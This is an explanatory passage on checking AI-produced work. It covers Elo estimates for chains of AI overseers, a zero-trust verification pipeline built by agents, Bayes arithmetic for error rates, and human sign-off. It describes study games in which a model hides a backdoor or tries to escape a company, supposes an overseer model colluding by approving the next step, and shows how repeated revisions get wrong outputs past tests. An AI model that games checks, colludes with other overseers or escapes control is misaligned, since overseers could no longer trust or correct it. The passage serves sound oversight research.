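Even a perfect test result supports only a limited claim. By the same arithmetic as for spot checks, a stack would have to catch about 3,000 seeded defects without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 0.1% of them. To show that it misses fewer than one in a million, it would have to catch about three million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues for a similar reason that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at the very low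 failure rates that life-critical systems need. For such systems, a sound checker provides much better evidence than a long run of successful tests.

### Chains of ever stronger overseers

Another proposal is to arrange AI overseers in a chain. People first use a model they trust to oversee a slightly more capable one. If that works, the second model oversees a third, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

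They treated each step as a game and gave both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. An overseer with rating G beats a model with rating H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%. The ratings depend on general capability and on which side the task favours. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

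Suppose the model to be overseen is 400 points more capable than the trusted one, and the task favours overseers by 400 points. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each has an 85% chance, and all four succeed 52% of the time. If the task favoured neither side, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. If it favoured overseers by 800 points, two steps would succeed 94% of the time. Under these assumptions, making outputs easier to check helps far more than adding steps.

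Engels and colleagues measured the ratings by having models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides between two persuasive models. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate result is weak, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

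The games were simple, the models deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. Shared errors would affect a chain differently from a stack. If the two 76% steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 58%. But a model that wrongly passed one step might deliberately approve the next, so no later step could repair the failure. These estimates are too rough to predict how real systems would behave, but they give no reason to rely on a chain of AI approvals alone.

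### A system that trusts no component by default

The most complete example of a measured stack comes from Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet. In network security, "zero trust" means that no device is trusted merely because of its place in the network. Philipp applies the principle to software verification, including the solvers, which can wrongly claim that a problem has no solution, and the AI agents that write the code. The system works in five steps:

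1. A person decides what to build and reviews the specification. Other agents look for counterexamples to it. The specification is then frozen, and the agents that implement it may not change it.
2. Agents use the proof assistant Isabelle to define what counts as a valid certificate and to prove that a valid certificate guarantees the claim. Isabelle generates a slow but dependable checker from these definitions.
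3. Other agents write a second, faster checker in Rust. They prove it correct with the verifier Verus, using a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions.
4. A solver has to supply a certificate with its answer. The answer generally counts only if both checkers accept the certificate.
5. A separate agent repeats the builds and tests from a clean start, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count.

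The agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. People reviewed the specifications, about 5,100 lines including the copies, but not the code or proofs. At 200 lines an hour, that review takes about 25 hours, whereas reading all 132,000 lines would take 660.

Philipp's main test was to check Verus itself. To verify a program, Verus turns it into many queries that in effect test whether any case violates the specification. It sends these queries to a solver called z3 and normally accepts the answers without checking them. Philipp's agents modified z3 to write certificates. The system then certified all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages, including those used to verify its own fast checkers. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates. The other 16 queries involved the bit-level representation of numbers, for which the system has only one checker.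 Checking everything took about as long as running Verus. But all 20 packages came from Philipp or the project's agents, so the result does not show how much of other people's code the system could handle.

Each product comes with a trust manifest. A tool compares this list with the code and reports any shortcut in a proof that the list does not mention. The main entries are:

| What users still trust | Reason given for trusting it |
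|---|---|
| Specifications and their copies | People and agents reviewed them, but no tool can prove that they express what people want |
| Isabelle's kernel and the compilers | The two checkers use different compilers, so one compiler fault should affect only one of them |
| The part of Verus that translates Rust into logic | Every accepted certificate also passes a checker that does not run Verus |
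| Programs that read the input files | Agents tested them with altered versions or compared them with a second implementation, but no person read them |
| Code that prints the verdict | A tool reports any change to it |
| Tools that enforce the rules for agents | Agents tested them, but nobody has proved them correct |

In mutation testing, verification caught 396 of 492 programs with small planted changes, or 80.5%. The other 96 changes were mostly harmless. For example, 32 made a checker reject more certificates than necessary, and ten made no difference. Five affected the code that prints the verdict, which the proofs did not yet cover, and the agents then extended the proofs to most of that code. An AI agent classified the 96 undetected changes, so its classification is also worth checking.

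The same method revealed a weak set of tests. For one program that reads input files, the agents' own tests caught only three of 18 targeted changes. Three of the 15 they missed were dangerous, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18. Separate tests with deliberately planted defects found no failures in the verified checkers but did find gaps in the process rules around them.

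The project also found soundness faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. In one case, z3 reported that no set drawn from the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 contains 0 and has four members when combined with itself, although the set of all four numbers does. One checker, drat-trim, read 010 as 8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as base-eight notation. It could therefore accept a refutation of conditions that were compatible. Within three days of Philipp's report, the developers of the solver clasp fixed both of its faults, and those of z3 fixed two of three.

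A solver called Sundance had a different fault, which checking the proof more carefully would not have caught. The input file assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2, but Sundance kept both assumptions and correctly proved that they contradict each other. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid, even though it was about the wrong problem. A checker therefore has to read the original question itself and confirm that the certificate answers it.

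Philipp acknowledges that all the agents used models from one family, which is a common-mode weakness. Using different kernels and solvers limits the damage for proofs, but nothing similar protects the specifications, the programs that read input files or the reviews. One specification failed four of its six reviews, while the agents' own validation tool reported complete success every time. Philipp suggests adding a second model family, but models from different companies share many errors, so it would probably help more to have a person who did not write the specification work through some examples by hand.

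### From a verdict to a probability

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on the stack's miss rate, how often it accepts right outputs, and how many outputs were wrong to begin with. Suppose 10% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and the stack accepts 2% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. Of 10,000 outputs, it accepts 20 of the 1,000 wrong ones and 8,550 of the 9,000 right ones. So 20 of the 8,570 accepted outputs are wrong, or about 0.2%.

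This is an application of Bayes' rule. If b is the share of all outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that pass and a the share of right ones that pass, the chance that an accepted output is wrong is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)a)

The result depends heavily on b. If the task is so hard that half the outputs are wrong, the same stack leaves about 2% of accepted outputs wrong. But only about 5% of its refusals are then mistaken, compared with nearly a third in the first example, where it refuses 450 right outputs along with 980 wrong ones.

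Both examples assume that the producer has not learned to get past the stack. If someone optimises the producer in the first example against these checks until half of its wrong outputs pass, the stack accepts 500 wrong outputs along with the 8,550 right ones. About 5.5% of accepted outputs are then wrong, 24 times the previous share, but the verdict looks the same to the person who receives it.

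This can happen without special training or bad intentions. If each new version of a wrong output has an independent 2% chance of passing, an agent that keeps revising has about a 50% chance of getting one through within 35 attempts. Repeated attempts are harmless against a sound checker with the right specification, but against tests and AI judges they gradually select for errors that those layers cannot detect. An organisation should therefore count attempts and keep at least one layer whose results never reach the producer.

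The difference between a 0.2% and a 5.5% chance of error can reverse a decision. Suppose the output is a program that pays a hospital's suppliers, and it saves $10,000 if it is right but loses $1 million if it is wrong. Accepting it gains about $7,600 on average at the lower error rate but loses about $46,000 at the higher one. If the hospital held each payment for a week so that staff could stop wrong ones, and this limited the loss to $50,000, accepting the program would gain about $6,700 on average even at the higher error rate.

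Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could kill someone or bankrupt the organisation. Small chances of error also add up. A hospital that accepts 1,000 outputs a year at an error rate of 0.2% should expect about two to be wrong, so it needs a way to notice and correct the mistakes.

### Accepting, refusing or asking for less

A person who has to decide on an output can follow this procedure:

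1. **Set the stakes first.** Before seeing the output, write down what would happen if the claim were false and how easily anyone could undo it. A persuasive output then cannot lower the standard.
2. **Match each important claim to a layer.** Use a sound checker wherever one exists, and make sure that the remaining layers don't all depend on the same model or data.
3. **Calculate the risk twice.** Use the joint miss rate from seeded defects, then repeat the calculation on the assumption that the producer has learned to pass. If the two results lead to different decisions, use the second unless the producer clearly had no chance to learn.
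4. **Read the trust manifest.** For each item, ask what would happen if it failed and whether anything else would stop the harm.
5. **Accept, refuse or ask for something else.** A narrower output makes a smaller claim that is easier to check, such as the insulin pump's dose limit instead of the patient's safety. A reversible one limits the harm if the claim is false.

Mo proposes three levels of review for AI research, depending on the stakes: automated checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review. People cannot fully review millions of lines, but they can still review the specification, the manifest and the results of the checks. The table applies this approach to other decisions.

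| If the claim is false | Evidence to require | If the evidence falls short | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss, easy to undo (a draft rota) | Automated checks | Use it and correct errors as they appear | The person who uses it |
| Serious loss, but recoverable (supplier payments) | Also a random sample and a look at every flagged item | Ask for a spending limit, a trial or a delay before payment | The manager who would have to cover the loss |
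| Possible injury or death (an insulin pump's dose limit) | A checked proof or full human review of each critical claim, with layers that have different weaknesses | Ask for a narrower claim, or refuse | A named specialist who has the power to refuse |
| Irreversible harm to many people (new controls for a power grid) | All of the above, a small trial and checks repeated by an outside organisation | Refuse | The organisation's leaders, with the regulator's approval |

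Refusing to use the program also has drawbacks. Staff who pay suppliers by hand make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between their error rate and the program's. This argument is weaker when the program could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, because a clerk's mistakes tend to be scattered.

### Who answers for the decision

An AI system has no career or reputation to lose, so it cannot answer for a decision as an employee can. Mo argues that people must remain accountable even when AI does the work, and that research papers should name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software. Agents may propose anything, but accountable people decide whether to accept proposals that change a decision or a contract between parts of the system. Few changes need this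 approval, so people can give each one proper attention.

The named person could become a scapegoat who signs hundreds of approvals a day and takes the blame when one goes wrong. To prevent this, the organisation has to limit what the signer is responsible for. The signer of a large program cannot answer for every line, but can reasonably answer for setting the stakes correctly, reading the specification, judging the manifest acceptable and choosing to proceed. The supplier should answer for the evidence it provides, and whoever runs the checkers for running them on the right files.

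The signer also needs enough time and real authority to refuse. An organisation can test this as it tests any other layer, by occasionally submitting an output it knows should be refused. If the signer approves it, the signature adds little protection, and the organisation should find out whether the cause is workload, pressure to approve or unclear evidence.

Each decision should have a short record of the claim, the checks and their versions, the manifest, the estimated risk and the signer's name. If someone later finds a bug in a checker, as happened with Lean's kernels, the records will show which decisions relied on it, so the people who made those decisions can reopen them.
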